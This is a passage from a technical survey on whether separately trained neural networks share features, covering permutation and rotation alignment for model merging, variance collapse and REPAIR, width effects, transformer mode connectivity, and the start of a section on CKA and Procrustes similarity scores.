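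The evidence for this is the gap between the scores with the original axes and with random ones, not the 0.27 itself. If all 768 dimensions of Pythia-160M's stream varied equally and independently, even an exact copy of the model would score only about 0.12 after a random rotation. The scores here are probably higher because most of the variation lies in far fewer directions, so even random axes are correlated with each other. A coordinate's best partner accounts for about 7% of its variance with the original axes and about 6% with random ones.

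The comparison with a second Pythia-160M, trained from a different seed, had the highest score, 0.30, but random rotation lowered it by about as much as in the other pairs. Sharing an architecture and training data thus made the two streams more alike overall without noticeably increasing the advantage of the original axes.

In every comparison, the best rotation that de Varda and colleagues could find scored far above the original coordinates, as one would expect if the models shared a lot of structure along directions other than the axes. De Varda and colleagues call the coordinates "partially canonical".

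Several coordinates can have the same best match, so the gap may come from only a few coordinates. Suppose one coordinate of model A tracks sentence length, and every coordinate of model B has a correlation of 0.3 with sentence length. That coordinate of A could then be the best match for every coordinate of B, giving a score of 0.3, even if no other coordinate of A had a counterpart. Rotating A would spread the length signal over many coordinates and lower the score. Averaging the scores from matching B to A and A to B reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. A strict one-to-one pairing would better show how many coordinates correspond.

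Another of their tests suggests that a few outlier coordinates don't fully explain why the original axes differ from random ones. For each model, they fitted linear readouts that predict properties such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant a word is. They first rescaled all coordinates to the same variance, so that very active ones had no advantage. In every model, the readouts relied on fewer coordinates with the original axes than with random ones. Each comparison is within one model, so it doesn't show that different models use corresponding coordinates for the same properties.

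To see when the gap appears, de Varda and colleagues compared pairs of Pythia models that differed only in seed and data order. They tested five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, at 29 points during training. The average gap was 0.003 before training, not clearly different from zero, and 0.014 by the end. Most of the growth came after about step 30,000 of 143,000. The preference for these coordinates therefore comes mostly from training, not from the architecture.

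In the larger models, the matching score peaked within the first 2,000 steps, then fell and only partly recovered. Over the same period, a rotation-invariant measure of the similarity between the models' geometry kept rising in the two largest sizes, so those runs were growing more alike in a way that coordinate matching mostly missed.

Adam alone would explain why the axes are special, but not why different runs put similar features on them. De Varda and colleagues suggest that the similarity comes from the MLP neurons. Adam scales the step separately for each output weight, which determines how much one neuron adds to one coordinate of the stream. A coordinate that gets most of its input from a few neurons would respond to the same things they do. If those neurons have partners in another run, the coordinate may have one too. Nobody has tested this, but it would fit the small size of the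 gap, since only a few percent of GPT-2's MLP neurons have close partners in other runs.

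## Why wider networks merge better after permutation

Most neurons have no close partner in another run, but averaging two very wide networks after permutation often causes almost no loss in performance. Ainsworth and colleagues varied the width of VGG-16 and ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 and measured the barriers that remained after weight matching. Networks of ordinary width still had barriers, but these shrank as width grew, and the widest ResNets had none. The researchers suspected that a network must be wide enough for the complexity of its data, and expected wider networks to merge better on ImageNet too.

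Wider networks may merge better because they have less superposition. A wide layer has more units for its features, so more features could have a neuron to themselves, which would make the neurons of two runs easier to match. Wide networks may also keep working even when averaged with a poorly matched network. Both explanations predict that barriers fall with width, but only the first predicts that paired neurons also become more alike. A low barrier between wide networks is therefore good evidence of shared neurons only if reduced superposition is the reason for it.

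### What averaging does to a poorly matched pair

Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022), in *REPAIR*, traced much of the barrier in standard networks to a loss of variance. Take two matched units in the first layer whose pre-activations X₁ and X₂ have the same variance v and a correlation of r. Both networks receive the same input, so the unit halfway between them computes exactly (X₁ + X₂)/2. Its variance is

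(v + v + 2rv)/4 = v(1 + r)/2

Averaging two matched units preserves all of their variance if they are perfect copies and half if they are unrelated. Jordan and colleagues put the typical correlation of matched units at about 0.4, which preserves 70% of the variance. That figure is an average over pairs that vary widely in how well they match. In the first layers of two ResNet-50s, some matched filters looked nearly identical and others had no close match.

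The formula is exact only for the first layer, because averaging has already changed the inputs to a merged network's deeper layers. But the losses seem to build up. If every layer kept 70% of the variance, less than a tenth would remain after seven layers. A network whose last layers barely vary with the input can't tell one image from another. Jordan and colleagues call this loss of variance "variance collapse". They found that the last layers of a merged 35-layer network on MNIST hardly varied with the input, even after alignment. In VGG and ResNet-50 networks, the variance fell more than tenfold by the final layers.

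Their correction, REPAIR, rescales and shifts each channel of the merged network so that its mean and standard deviation equal the averages of those in the two original networks. It works as follows:

1. Run training images through both original networks and record each channel's mean and standard deviation.
2. Add a BatchNorm layer after each layer that needs correcting. BatchNorm brings every channel to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then applies a scale and a shift, which REPAIR sets to the target values.
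3. Run about 5,000 training images through the merged network, so that the new layers can measure the statistics they have to correct.
4. Freeze the new layers and fold their scales and shifts into the neighbouring weights.

For a pair with a correlation of 0.4, the first-layer correction at the midpoint is a factor of about 1.2. Small factors like this, applied throughout a network, make a large difference to the merged network's accuracy:

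| Networks merged after permutation | Dataset | Accuracy before rescaling | Accuracy after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 66.0% | 94.1% |
| ResNet-20, 8 times wider, BatchNorm | CIFAR-10 | 32.3% | 94.4% |
| ResNet-20, 8 times wider, LayerNorm | CIFAR-10 | 90.3% | 93.2% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | below 1% | 56.5% |
| ResNet-50, twice as wide | ImageNet | below 1% | 64.2% |

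Rescaling does not improve the match between the original networks' neurons. It multiplies a channel by a positive number and adds a constant, neither of which changes correlation. The averaged unit's correlation with each original unit is √((1 + r)/2), before and after rescaling. For r = 0.4 that is 0.84, and even for two unrelated units it is 0.71. The merged network therefore still carries much of each original unit's signal, but too weakly, and rescaling restores its strength. A low barrier after rescaling is compatible with pairs in which each neuron accounts for only 16% of its partner's variance (r = 0.4).

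The LayerNorm row helps explain the success of *Git Re-Basin*. Ainsworth and colleagues replaced the usual BatchNorm layers in their ResNets with LayerNorm. LayerNorm rescales the activations for every new input, which probably stops the losses from building up. BatchNorm doesn't do this because it uses fixed statistics after training. According to Jordan and colleagues, this is why an earlier, more flexible alignment method still left a barrier of 16 percentage points on standard ResNets.

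Jordan and colleagues see their low barriers as support for the permutation conjecture, but they acknowledge that a rescaled network is no longer strictly on the straight line between the two originals. *The Non-Local Model Merging Problem* (Sharma, Roy and Dziugaite, 2024) reports the same collapse in merges of networks that started from different pretrained models and then learned different tasks. With permutation alone, these merged networks were far less accurate than those whose originals shared a pretrained model. Rescaling the activations for each task helped considerably.

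### Neuron correlation as networks get wider

The formula (1 + r)/2 doesn't contain the width. If variance collapse were the whole problem, extra width could help only by raising r.

Brown and colleagues tested whether matched neurons are more strongly correlated in wider networks. Using Jordan and colleagues' set-up, they trained pairs of ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10, at widths from the ordinary one up to 32 times that. They matched each pair's neurons by correlation, then averaged the correlation between matched neurons over all layers. This average stayed almost constant across widths and remained far below 1, while the barrier after permutation fell as width increased.

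The barrier also fell with width when the neurons weren't permuted. Jordan and colleagues had missed this because they hadn't reset the BatchNorm statistics of their unpermuted merged networks, so variance collapse hid the improvement.

In the most direct test of noise tolerance, Brown and colleagues averaged a trained network with a random one whose weights had the same norms. The random network had learned nothing, so it could only act as noise. Averaging harmed wide networks less than narrow ones. They concluded that merging makes the neurons of separate runs seem more similar than they are, and that robustness to noise explains much of the effect of width.

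They also compared pairs of trained networks with pairs of untrained ones. At all but the narrowest widths, the untrained pairs had the higher correlation after matching, which Brown and colleagues take as evidence against convergent learning at the level of neurons. The result does show that training isn't making the neurons converge on one common set. But untrained networks have no learned features to share, so their higher score also shows that this correlation is a crude measure of shared features. A likely reason is that images vary mostly along a few directions, such as overall brightness, and random filters all respond to those. Training can make the filters more specific, which gives two runs more ways to differ.

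The flat correlation is strong evidence against the simplest version of the superposition explanation, in which better matches lower the barrier, but it doesn't show which part of that explanation is wrong. A wider network might learn more features instead of giving each old one more room. Or it might divide a feature among several neurons, which lowers the correlation between matched neurons even without superposition. Brown and colleagues did not measure superposition, so their results can't distinguish these cases. An average over all layers could also hide better matches in some layers and worse ones in others.

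### Merging without any permutation

In October 2025, Ito and colleagues further tested merging without permutation. They trained fully connected networks (MLPs) on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, and VGG-11 and ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10. They widened each architecture in steps and merged pairs of separately trained networks by plain averaging, resetting the BatchNorm statistics in networks that had them. The merged networks' accuracy rose steadily with width until it nearly equalled that of the originals. For the widest networks, accuracy also stayed high when the neurons were shuffled at random before merging.

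These are the barriers at the midpoint for the widest networks, averaged over three merges:

| Network | Dataset | Width | Accuracy barrier, no permutation | Accuracy barrier, weight matching | Loss barrier, no permutation | Loss barrier, weight matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | MNIST | 16× | 0.5 points | 0.0 points | 0.013 | −0.003 |
| MLP | Fashion-MNIST | 16× | 2.5 points | 4.9 points | 0.056 | 0.155 |
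| VGG-11 | CIFAR-10 | 16× | 1.3 points | 7.0 points | 0.066 | 0.177 |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 32× | 2.7 points | 5.1 points | 0.087 | 0.173 |

In three of the four rows, the barrier is larger with the permutation than without it. This doesn't show that matching does harm, because each row has only three merges and their results vary widely (the 4.9 has a standard deviation of 4.4). Elsewhere, Ito and colleagues write that permutation tends to reduce the barrier at every width, which is hard to reconcile with these rows.

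How can unmatched networks merge at all? Consider one neuron in the second layer. In network A it has incoming weights a and receives activations hᴬ, so it computes a · hᴬ. The neuron in the same position in network B computes b · hᴮ. Suppose that the first layer of the merged network produces the average of hᴬ and hᴮ. The merged neuron's weights are the average of a and b, so it computes

¼(a · hᴬ + b · hᴮ + a · hᴮ + b · hᴬ)

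If the two networks are copies, all four terms are equal and the neuron computes what it did before. If they are unrelated, the last two terms combine one network's weights with the other's activations. Each is a sum of d products, where d is the width of the layer. Training has arranged for the products in a · hᴬ to add up to something useful, but those in a · hᴮ have more or less random signs and mostly cancel. In the best case, the mixed terms are smaller by a factor of about √d. In a very wide layer, what remains is

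¼(a · hᴬ + b · hᴮ)

This is half the average of what the two original neurons compute. If the same happens in every later layer, the merged network outputs a scaled-down average of the two networks' outputs. Averaging networks' outputs, known as ensembling, is a standard way to improve predictions, so the merged network should classify well.

Ito and colleagues gave a general version of this argument and checked its steps. As width increased, the mixed terms shrank relative to the networks' own terms in every layer after the first. The argument also requires the ReLU of a sum to be close to the sum of the ReLUs. That fails for a single pair such as 1 and −1, but for two long vectors of independent normal numbers, the two results point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.93. The approximation was even closer in wide trained networks, where most neurons were almost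 inactive and the active neurons of one network seldom coincided with those of the other.

These mergers need a temperature correction because their outputs shrink. An MLP with three hidden layers has three layers after the first, so its merged output is about one eighth of the average. A classifier converts its class scores into probabilities with a softmax. With two classes, a lead of 8 gives the favoured class a probability of 99.97%, while a lead of 1 gives it only 73%. The merged network still predicts the same label, but its loss is much higher because it is much less certain. Multiplying all the scores by one constant fixes this without changing any label. Ito and colleagues fitted the constant on 20% of the test images and measured the loss on the rest. The near-zero loss barriers depend on this correction, so they are not barriers in the original sense. In VGG-11 and ResNet-20, the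 outputs shrank less, presumably because BatchNorm restored much of the scale.

Ito and colleagues also tested whether tolerance of random noise could explain their results. They moved a trained network in a random direction, by the distance between two trained networks. With moderate extra width, this hardly affected accuracy, because the change was spread over more weights and the hidden activations stayed similar. But the hidden activations of two separately trained networks were not similar. The merged network also needed the temperature correction to reach a low loss, which it shouldn't have if the second network were only noise. Ito and colleagues conclude that the merged network contains both networks' functions side by side. This mechanism differs from the one Brown and colleagues proposed, but it doesn't require matching neurons either.

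Width alone is not enough, however. The main experiments used a weight decay of 0.003. When Ito and colleagues reduced it to 0.0001, large barriers returned in VGG-11 and ResNet-20, the mixed terms no longer vanished, and the ReLU approximation failed. Their explanation is that strong weight decay and width both push the weight matrices towards low rank, which means that each layer responds to only a few directions of its input. (A sentence in their appendix says that smaller weight decay gives smaller barriers, which contradicts the main text.)

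### What the permutation still contributes

Permutation matters at ordinary widths. Jordan and colleagues also applied their rescaling to unaligned networks. Rescaling alone worked when the merged network was close to either original, but near the midpoint, the merged ResNet-18, VGG-11 and ResNet-50 networks needed alignment as well.

Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, reported that an aligned partner can even improve a network slightly. They trained 100 ResNet-20s with 16 times the ordinary width, aligned them in 50 pairs by weight matching, and moved each network a tenth of the way towards its partner:

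| Direction of the move | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Aligned partner | +0.18 points |
| Unaligned partner | −0.07 points |
| Random direction, same distance | 0.00 points |
| Aligned partner, with about half of the weight changes reversed | −0.08 points |

A gain of 0.18 points is about 18 images out of the 10,000 in the test set, but Kiss and colleagues consistently found gains across pairs and in other networks. If the aligned partner acted only as noise, moving towards it would be no better than moving in a random direction. So alignment puts some of the partner's weights where they are useful.

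The gain doesn't seem to come from copying the partner's answers, though. On average, 60 images changed from wrong to right. The partner's top answer was correct for 41 of them, but an unrelated third network's top answer was correct for 39. Kiss and colleagues suggest that the partner acts as a kind of informed regularization, which sharpens decisions the first network was already close to making.

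*Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching* (2024) reports that a permutation reduces the distance between two networks' weights less than people had thought. The permutation mainly aligns the singular vectors with the largest singular values, which are the directions that the weight matrices amplify most. Each of these directions usually runs across many neurons, so a permutation can roughly align the strongest shared ones even if most paired neurons correlate only weakly.

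Sharma and colleagues, whose strong version of the permutation conjecture requires a single ordering for each network, report two results that fit this picture. Deleting the smallest weights did not affect weight matching, but deleting weights at random made it worse, so matching relies on the large weights. They also applied a permutation found at the end of training to earlier checkpoints of the same two VGG-16 runs. This reduced the error barrier from about 70% to between 3% and 8% throughout training, so the permutation probably did not just exploit chance similarities in the final weights.

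One test of the strong version used three separately trained networks, A, B and C. A and B were each aligned to C, then merged without being aligned to each other. If all runs had the same list of features, one per neuron, this indirect alignment would work as well as aligning A and B directly. In VGG-16 and ResNet-20 networks, the barrier between A and B was much higher with indirect alignment, although it fell as the networks got wider.

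Weak matches would produce this result. If the neurons of A and B each have a correlation of 0.4 with their partners in C, and the parts they don't share with C are unrelated to each other, the resulting A and B pairs have a correlation of only 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Averaging them leaves 58% of the variance, compared with 70% after direct alignment. Sharma and colleagues note that better matching algorithms might close the gap, and they conjecture that sufficiently wide networks satisfy the strong version. But barriers fall with width even between unaligned networks, so the decline after alignment would be good evidence for the conjecture only if it were faster than the decline without it.

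### Varying superposition at a fixed width

Nobody seems to have changed the amount of superposition at a fixed width and measured the barrier. Ito and colleagues' weight decay experiment comes closest, since weight decay changes the amount of superposition in toy models. But weight decay also changes the rank of the weights and the number of active neurons, and they did not measure superposition. Existing theory doesn't show how superposition affects the barrier either. *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026) proves a result about low-loss regions in shallow networks, but notes that its theorem doesn't identify permutations or claim linear connectivity.

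A direct test could use small networks trained on artificial data, where the researcher knows every feature. The hidden layer would need a ReLU, because the linear hidden layer of the original toy models can rotate freely. The researcher would keep the layer's width fixed and make the features more numerous or sparser, so that the networks packed more of them into each neuron. At each setting, the researcher would train several networks and measure the number of features per neuron, the correlation of matched neurons, the barrier after matching and rescaling, and the damage from averaging with a random network.

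If superposition causes the barrier by making matches worse, networks with more features per neuron should have lower correlations and higher barriers, even when they tolerate a random partner equally well. If only tolerance matters, equally tolerant networks should have similar barriers regardless of how many features each neuron represents. Changing the data also changes how hard the task is, so we would need to measure each barrier relative to a baseline, such as the loss of a network that ignores its input.

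The two explanations may also be linked. In a layer with a lot of superposition, the features already interfere with each other, so the layer can tolerate less noise from a partner network. Extra width could reduce this interference, and so let a network tolerate more noise, without making its neurons more like those of another run. Superposition would then partly explain why wide networks merge well, which would be consistent with the flat correlation and falling barrier that Brown and colleagues saw.

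## Adding rotations when aligning the weights of transformers

Permuting the neurons removes most of the loss barrier between wide image networks, but much less of the barrier between transformers. One possible reason is that a permutation can't undo a rotation of the residual stream or of the coordinates inside an attention head. If so, allowing rotations should lower the barriers that remain after permuting.

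### Merging transformers with permutations alone

In *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations*, Verma and Elbayad (2024) merged BERT models, which learn by filling in masked words. They trained five models from different seeds and merged each of the ten pairs, matching units by the correlation of their activations. For attention, they first found the best pairing of coordinates within every possible pair of heads, then used the resulting scores to pair the heads.

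Without any permutation, the barrier was 4.95. Permuting the MLP neurons reduced it to 4.31, and permuting the heads as well reduced it to 3.71, which is still a very large rise for a language model. Matched units had an average correlation of at most 0.3. Changing the amount of text used to compute the correlations made little difference.

Permuting the residual stream made the merged models worse. All layers have to share one permutation of the stream, and the shared permutations that Verma and Elbayad computed raised the barrier from 4.95 to between 7.3 and 7.6. In the stream, correlation must have been a poor guide to which pairing gives a low loss. Verma and Elbayad point out that sharing one permutation leaves little freedom to find a good match, but this can't explain why matching was worse than leaving the stream in its original order, because the original order is one of the allowed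 permutations.

*Transformer Fusion with Optimal Transport* (2023) instead loosens the one-to-one pairing. Its soft alignment can match a unit to several partners with different weights, which turned out to matter for transformers. However, soft alignment generally changes the function computed by the network being aligned, so it isn't a symmetry.

### Rotations inside attention heads

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers*, added rotations within each head. Rotating a head's queries and keys together leaves its attention scores unchanged, so one can look for the rotation R that brings network B's weights closest to network A's:

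minimize ‖W_Qᴬ − RW_Qᴮ‖² + ‖W_Kᴬ − RW_Kᴮ‖²

This is another Procrustes problem, and its solution is R = UVᵀ, where USVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of W_Qᴬ(W_Qᴮ)ᵀ + W_Kᴬ(W_Kᴮ)ᵀ. The same method gives a second rotation for the value and output matrices. Matching a pair of models took less than four seconds.

Matching improved the averaged models only modestly. RoBERTa language models fine-tuned on different datasets scored almost the same after averaging, with or without matching. For the larger DeBERTa models, matching raised the average score for recognizing names from 27.5 to 31.3. These models started from the same pretrained weights, so their heads probably shared most of their coordinates already.

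Two pretrained vision transformers were a harder test. When their weights were simply averaged, matching raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 7.6% to 10.2%, about the 10% expected from guessing. With the best merging method, matching raised accuracy from 32.1% to 32.5%. The researchers tried matching different layers and kept the merged model with the best validation score, so some of the gain may come from that choice.

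Rotating heads helps little if the residual streams aren't aligned. Each row of W_Q is a direction in the stream. If B's stream is rotated relative to A's, the entries of W_Qᴬ(W_Qᴮ)ᵀ are dot products between vectors whose coordinates refer to different axes, and no rotation inside the head can correct that.

Tran and colleagues avoided this problem by resetting the first attention layer of a trained six-layer transformer and retraining only that layer, several times from different seeds, so all the retrained layers read from and wrote to the same stream. In models without rotary encoding, only pairing the heads left 62% to 91% of the loss barrier that plain averaging produced. Also aligning the coordinates inside each head with an orthogonal matrix reduced this to 10% to 16%, and refining these matrices into general invertible ones reduced it to 7% to 10%. Rotations can thus remove most of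 the barrier that remains after permuting heads, at least when only one layer differs.

When Tran and colleagues reset and retrained all the attention and MLP layers, they found low-loss lines only on small datasets. On ImageNet and three large text datasets, barriers remained even after they tried many head orderings and seeds. Their method aligned the heads and the MLP neurons but did not rotate the residual stream. They note that their failure to find a low-loss line, like earlier failed searches for a permutation, can't rule out that one exists.

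### Rotating the residual stream

In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) aligned the residual stream as well. Their four classes of symmetry are permutations, semi-permutations, orthogonal maps and invertible maps. Semi-permutations can reorder units, but they can also split a unit into parts whose shares add up to 1. For example, one ReLU neuron can become two that receive 30% and 70% of its input. Semi-permutations can split attention heads in the same way.

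Their weight matching uses no data. It extends the method in *Git Re-Basin* by adding one rotation for the whole stream:

1. Convert both networks to the RMSNorm form with all gains set to 1, so that rotating the stream leaves their functions unchanged.
2. Collect the weight vectors that read from or write to the stream, and stack them as the rows of a table with one column per stream dimension. This gives a table Tᴬ for network A and Tᴮ for network B.
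3. Find the orthogonal matrix Q that minimizes ‖Tᴬ − TᴮQᵀ‖². The solution is Q = UVᵀ, where USVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of (Tᴬ)ᵀTᴮ.
4. Rotate B's heads by Q. For every pair of heads in a layer, measure how much the products W_QᵀW_K and W_OW_V differ, then solve the assignment problem to pair the heads. These products don't depend on the coordinates inside a head.
5. Pair the MLP neurons in each layer by solving the assignment problem with the score table W₁ᴬQ(W₁ᴮ)ᵀ + (W₂ᴬ)ᵀQW₂ᴮ.
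6. Reorder B's heads and neurons accordingly and return to step 2.

The steps need repeating because each depends on the others. Step 3 compares the tables row by row, so it works best when the neurons are already in matching order, but steps 4 and 5 need the rotation to find that order. In language models, token embeddings can provide a starting point, because their rows already correspond if both models use the same vocabulary.

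Learned matching starts from this solution and adjusts it to lower the loss of the merged network. At each step, it transforms B, averages it with A using a random weight between 0.4 and 0.6, and computes the merged network's loss on a batch of training data. It then updates the rotation and the permutations by gradient descent and replaces each adjusted matrix with the nearest orthogonal matrix or permutation, so B's function stays the same.

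Theus and colleagues tested these methods on small transformers with six layers. They trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and two GPT-2-style models on BookCorpus, a collection of books. These are the loss barriers:

| Alignment | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | BookCorpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching, as in Verma and Elbayad | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
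| Weight matching, stream rotated | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, stream permuted | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching, stream rotated | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The last two rows isolate the effect of the rotation. With learned matching, replacing the stream's permutation with a rotation removed the barrier for the vision transformers and about three quarters of it for the language models.

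In a second comparison, on CIFAR-10, Theus and colleagues ran weight matching without training on the loss, once with a rotation of the residual stream and once with a permutation. The barrier fell steadily for about five rounds with the rotation, while repeating the steps with the permutation brought no significant improvement. This comparison is better evidence about the networks themselves, because neither version could adapt to the data.

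Any rotation can be split into turns within separate planes. Theus and colleagues found that the angles of these turns in the weight-matching rotation were spread evenly around the circle, as they would be in a random rotation, so the two streams had no common set of axes to begin with. Learned matching then changed the rotation by less than 45 degrees in most planes and left the pairings of heads and neurons essentially unchanged. Small corrections to the rotation therefore account for most of the difference between a barrier of 0.36 and no barrier.

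### The barrier that remains with AdamW and Muon

Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, repeated the alignment with small GPT-2 models on five text datasets. They trained some models with AdamW and others with Muon, and joined pairs trained with the same optimizer. After learned matching with a rotation, the straight line between two models still had a barrier on every dataset:

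| Dataset | AdamW, straight line | Muon, straight line | AdamW, bent path | Muon, bent path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| enwik8 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| WikiText-103 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Stories | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| BookCorpus | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| One Billion Word | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Adam's updates depend on the choice of coordinates, whereas Muon treats rotated copies of a weight matrix alike. If this dependence caused the remaining barrier, pairs trained with Muon should merge much better. Their barriers were lower on every dataset, but only by 0.01 to 0.08, so most of the barrier must have another cause.

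The bent path has two straight segments that meet at a third network, whose weights are all trained. Curved low-loss paths also exist even between unaligned networks, so a low barrier along the bent path is weak evidence that the two original networks are alike.

A bent path also connected a model trained with AdamW to one trained with Muon. The loss stayed between 3.48 and 3.55 along the path, but the stable rank of the weight matrix in the layer shown rose from 61 to 140. The stable rank is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest squared value, and is roughly the number of directions that the matrix uses strongly. Rotations and permutations don't change singular values, so no such alignment could make these two networks identical, even though a low-loss path connects them.

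The choice of optimizer can also rule out a low-loss path between solutions. Zhang, Kim and colleagues constructed a dataset for a network with two hidden neurons on which every continuous path between the kind of solution AdamW favours and the kind Muon favours reaches a loss of at least ½.

### Transforming both models

Li and Shen extended learned matching to public pretrained models with up to 7 billion parameters. The models in a pair often also differed in training data. For example, one Pythia model of each size was trained on the Pile, a large text collection, and the other on a version with duplicates removed.

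Their method, dual learned matching, transforms both models instead of keeping one fixed. It also learns an invertible matrix for the queries and keys of each head, and another for the values and outputs. The pairings of heads and neurons stay as weight matching left them, since letting them change altered none of them. Each training step works as follows:

1. Apply the current transformations to both models.
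2. Draw a mixing weight λ between 0 and 1 and average the models with it.
3. Compute the averaged model's loss on a batch of data.
4. Adjust both sets of transformations by gradient descent to lower that loss.

They keep the stream matrix orthogonal throughout by writing it as Q = (I + S)(I − S)⁻¹, where Sᵀ = −S. Every such S gives an orthogonal Q, so gradient descent can change S freely.

These are their loss barriers, on ImageNet for the vision transformers (ViT) and on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, for Pythia:

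| Model | No alignment | Weight matching | Learned matching (Theus and colleagues) | Dual learned matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Small | 6.58 | 6.58 | 2.18 | 1.11 |
| ViT-Base | 6.57 | 6.50 | 2.00 | 0.82 |
| ViT-Large | 6.47 | 6.48 | 1.23 | 0.66 |
| Pythia-14M | 9.89 | 8.17 | 1.26 | 0.86 |
| Pythia-160M | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Pythia-410M | 4.99 | 5.65 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| Pythia-1B | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.42 | 0.23 |

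Weight matching hardly helped, even though Li and Shen describe a version that includes the rotation of the stream. By contrast, it succeeded in the small models of Theus and colleagues. Li and Shen suggest that small misalignments can build up over many layers. In the vision models, a somewhat better alignment might also not lower the barrier noticeably, because the merged network is close to random guessing. Guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes gives a loss of 6.9, and the barrier is near 6.5.

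The barrier of 0.18 at 160 million parameters, which Li and Shen call near zero, corresponds to a perplexity about 20% higher than at the ends of the line. The barrier was also 0.18 for Pythia-6.9B, but it was higher for other large pairs. It was 0.55 for two models with 1.8 billion parameters trained on different text collections, and 1.53 for two versions of OLMo-7B, where perplexity along the line rose from about 11 to 52. Li and Shen conclude that the result depends on more than size, for instance on the training data and the course of training.

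The two ViT-Large models classify 85.8% and 83.0% of ImageNet images correctly. After dual learned matching, accuracy stayed above 69% at every point tested along the line, whereas before alignment it was about 0.1% near the middle.

Li and Shen also tested the transformations inside the heads separately. Without them, the barrier for ViT-Base was 1.48. Allowing only orthogonal matrices reduced it to 0.88, and allowing general invertible matrices reduced it to 0.82, so rotations provided most of the benefit here too. In Pythia-160M, removing the transformations of values and outputs doubled the barrier. Removing those of queries and keys did not change it, possibly because rotary encoding restricts them.

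Transforming both models allows no more alignments than transforming one. If A's stream is rotated by Q_A and B's by Q_B before averaging, rotating the whole merged network back by Q_Aᵀ leaves its function unchanged and is equivalent to leaving A alone and rotating B by Q_AᵀQ_B. Li and Shen prove this for all their transformations. Yet learning transformations for both models reduced the barrier from 1.05 to 0.82 for ViT-Base and from 0.27 to 0.18 for Pythia-160M. The improvement must come from easier optimization. The barrier after learned matching therefore depends on both how similar the models are and how well the search went.

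### Why a learned path is weak evidence of shared features

Learned matching minimizes the loss of the merged network, so a low loss is partly a sign that this training worked. This result proves that a low-loss line connects two networks that compute the same functions as the originals. The method never compares features, so a low loss doesn't by itself show that the networks have the same ones.

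The transformations also have a lot of room to adapt to the data. For ViT-Base, they have about 1.5 million adjustable parameters, and Li and Shen trained them for about five passes over ImageNet. For most of the language models, they trained the transformations on about 400 million tokens of WikiText. They measured the barriers on separate test data, so memorized examples can't explain them, but the transformations could still have adapted to that kind of text.

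The perplexities along the line suggest that they did. For Pythia-6.9B, perplexity fell from 13.2 at one end to 9.7 a tenth of the way along, then rose to 15.7 in the middle. Before alignment, the same small step raised perplexity. Rotations can't change the models at the ends, but they can affect which weight changes the partner contributes, and some of those changes evidently adapt the model to WikiText. The loss rises by 0.48 from its lowest point on the line, more than twice the reported barrier of 0.18.

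Results on other tasks support this reading. Pythia-1B correctly answers 83.9% of the science questions in SciQ. The model merged by dual learned matching answered 64.4% correctly, although its barrier on WikiText was only 0.23. On ARC-Easy, another set of science questions, accuracy fell from 56.7% to 37.2%. Li and Shen think training the transformations on more text might help. The merged model has lost much of what both originals could do, so the low barrier doesn't even show that models along the line keep the same function on other kinds of input.

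However, the effect of the starting point is some evidence that the two networks share structure. When Theus and colleagues started learned matching from the weight-matching solution, the barrier vanished within one or two passes over the data, but a barrier remained after 15 passes when they started without any matching. Gradient descent could not easily create the connection by itself, so weight matching must have found some of this shared structure. Because weight matching uses only the weights, the barrier's drop from 1.69 to 0.36 on CIFAR-10 is better evidence of similarity than the later drop to zero.

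Even so, the shared structure could be the geometry of the residual stream rather than a list of features. A rotation can align a feature in one network with a mixture of features in the other, and the rotation that best aligns the weights may not best align the activations.

Learned matching might also lower the loss by keeping the two networks' signals apart, as happens when very wide image networks merge without matched neurons. This seems unlikely in the small vision transformers, where the learned rotation stayed close to the one that best aligned the weights. This explanation is harder to rule out in the larger models, where weight matching barely lowered the barrier.

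One control that could help separate these explanations is to run learned matching between a trained model and a partner whose weights have been shuffled within each matrix, which keeps the weights' sizes but destroys what the partner learned. If the barrier, measured from the trained model's loss, fell almost as much as it does with a real partner, the drop would be weak evidence of shared features. If the barrier stayed high, the drop with a real partner must depend on something that partner learned. One could then check whether the learned rotation maps directions with a known meaning in one model onto the directions with the same meaning in the other.

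## What high or low CKA and Procrustes scores say about shared features

Researchers can also compare two networks without merging them, by running both on the same inputs and summarizing how similar their activations are in one number. Two common scores, centered kernel alignment (CKA) and Procrustes similarity, don't change when activations are rotated, so they avoid the main weakness of pairing units. But even with unlimited data, two runs can score high when they learned different features, or low when they learned the same ones.

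### How the scores work

Let Yᴬ and Yᴮ be the activation tables of two networks, with a row per unit and a column per input, after subtracting each unit's mean. Linear CKA, the usual version, is

CKA = ‖Yᴬ(Yᴮ)ᵀ‖² / (‖Yᴬ(Yᴬ)ᵀ‖ · ‖Yᴮ(Yᴮ)ᵀ‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The numerator adds up the squared covariances between every unit of A and every unit of B.

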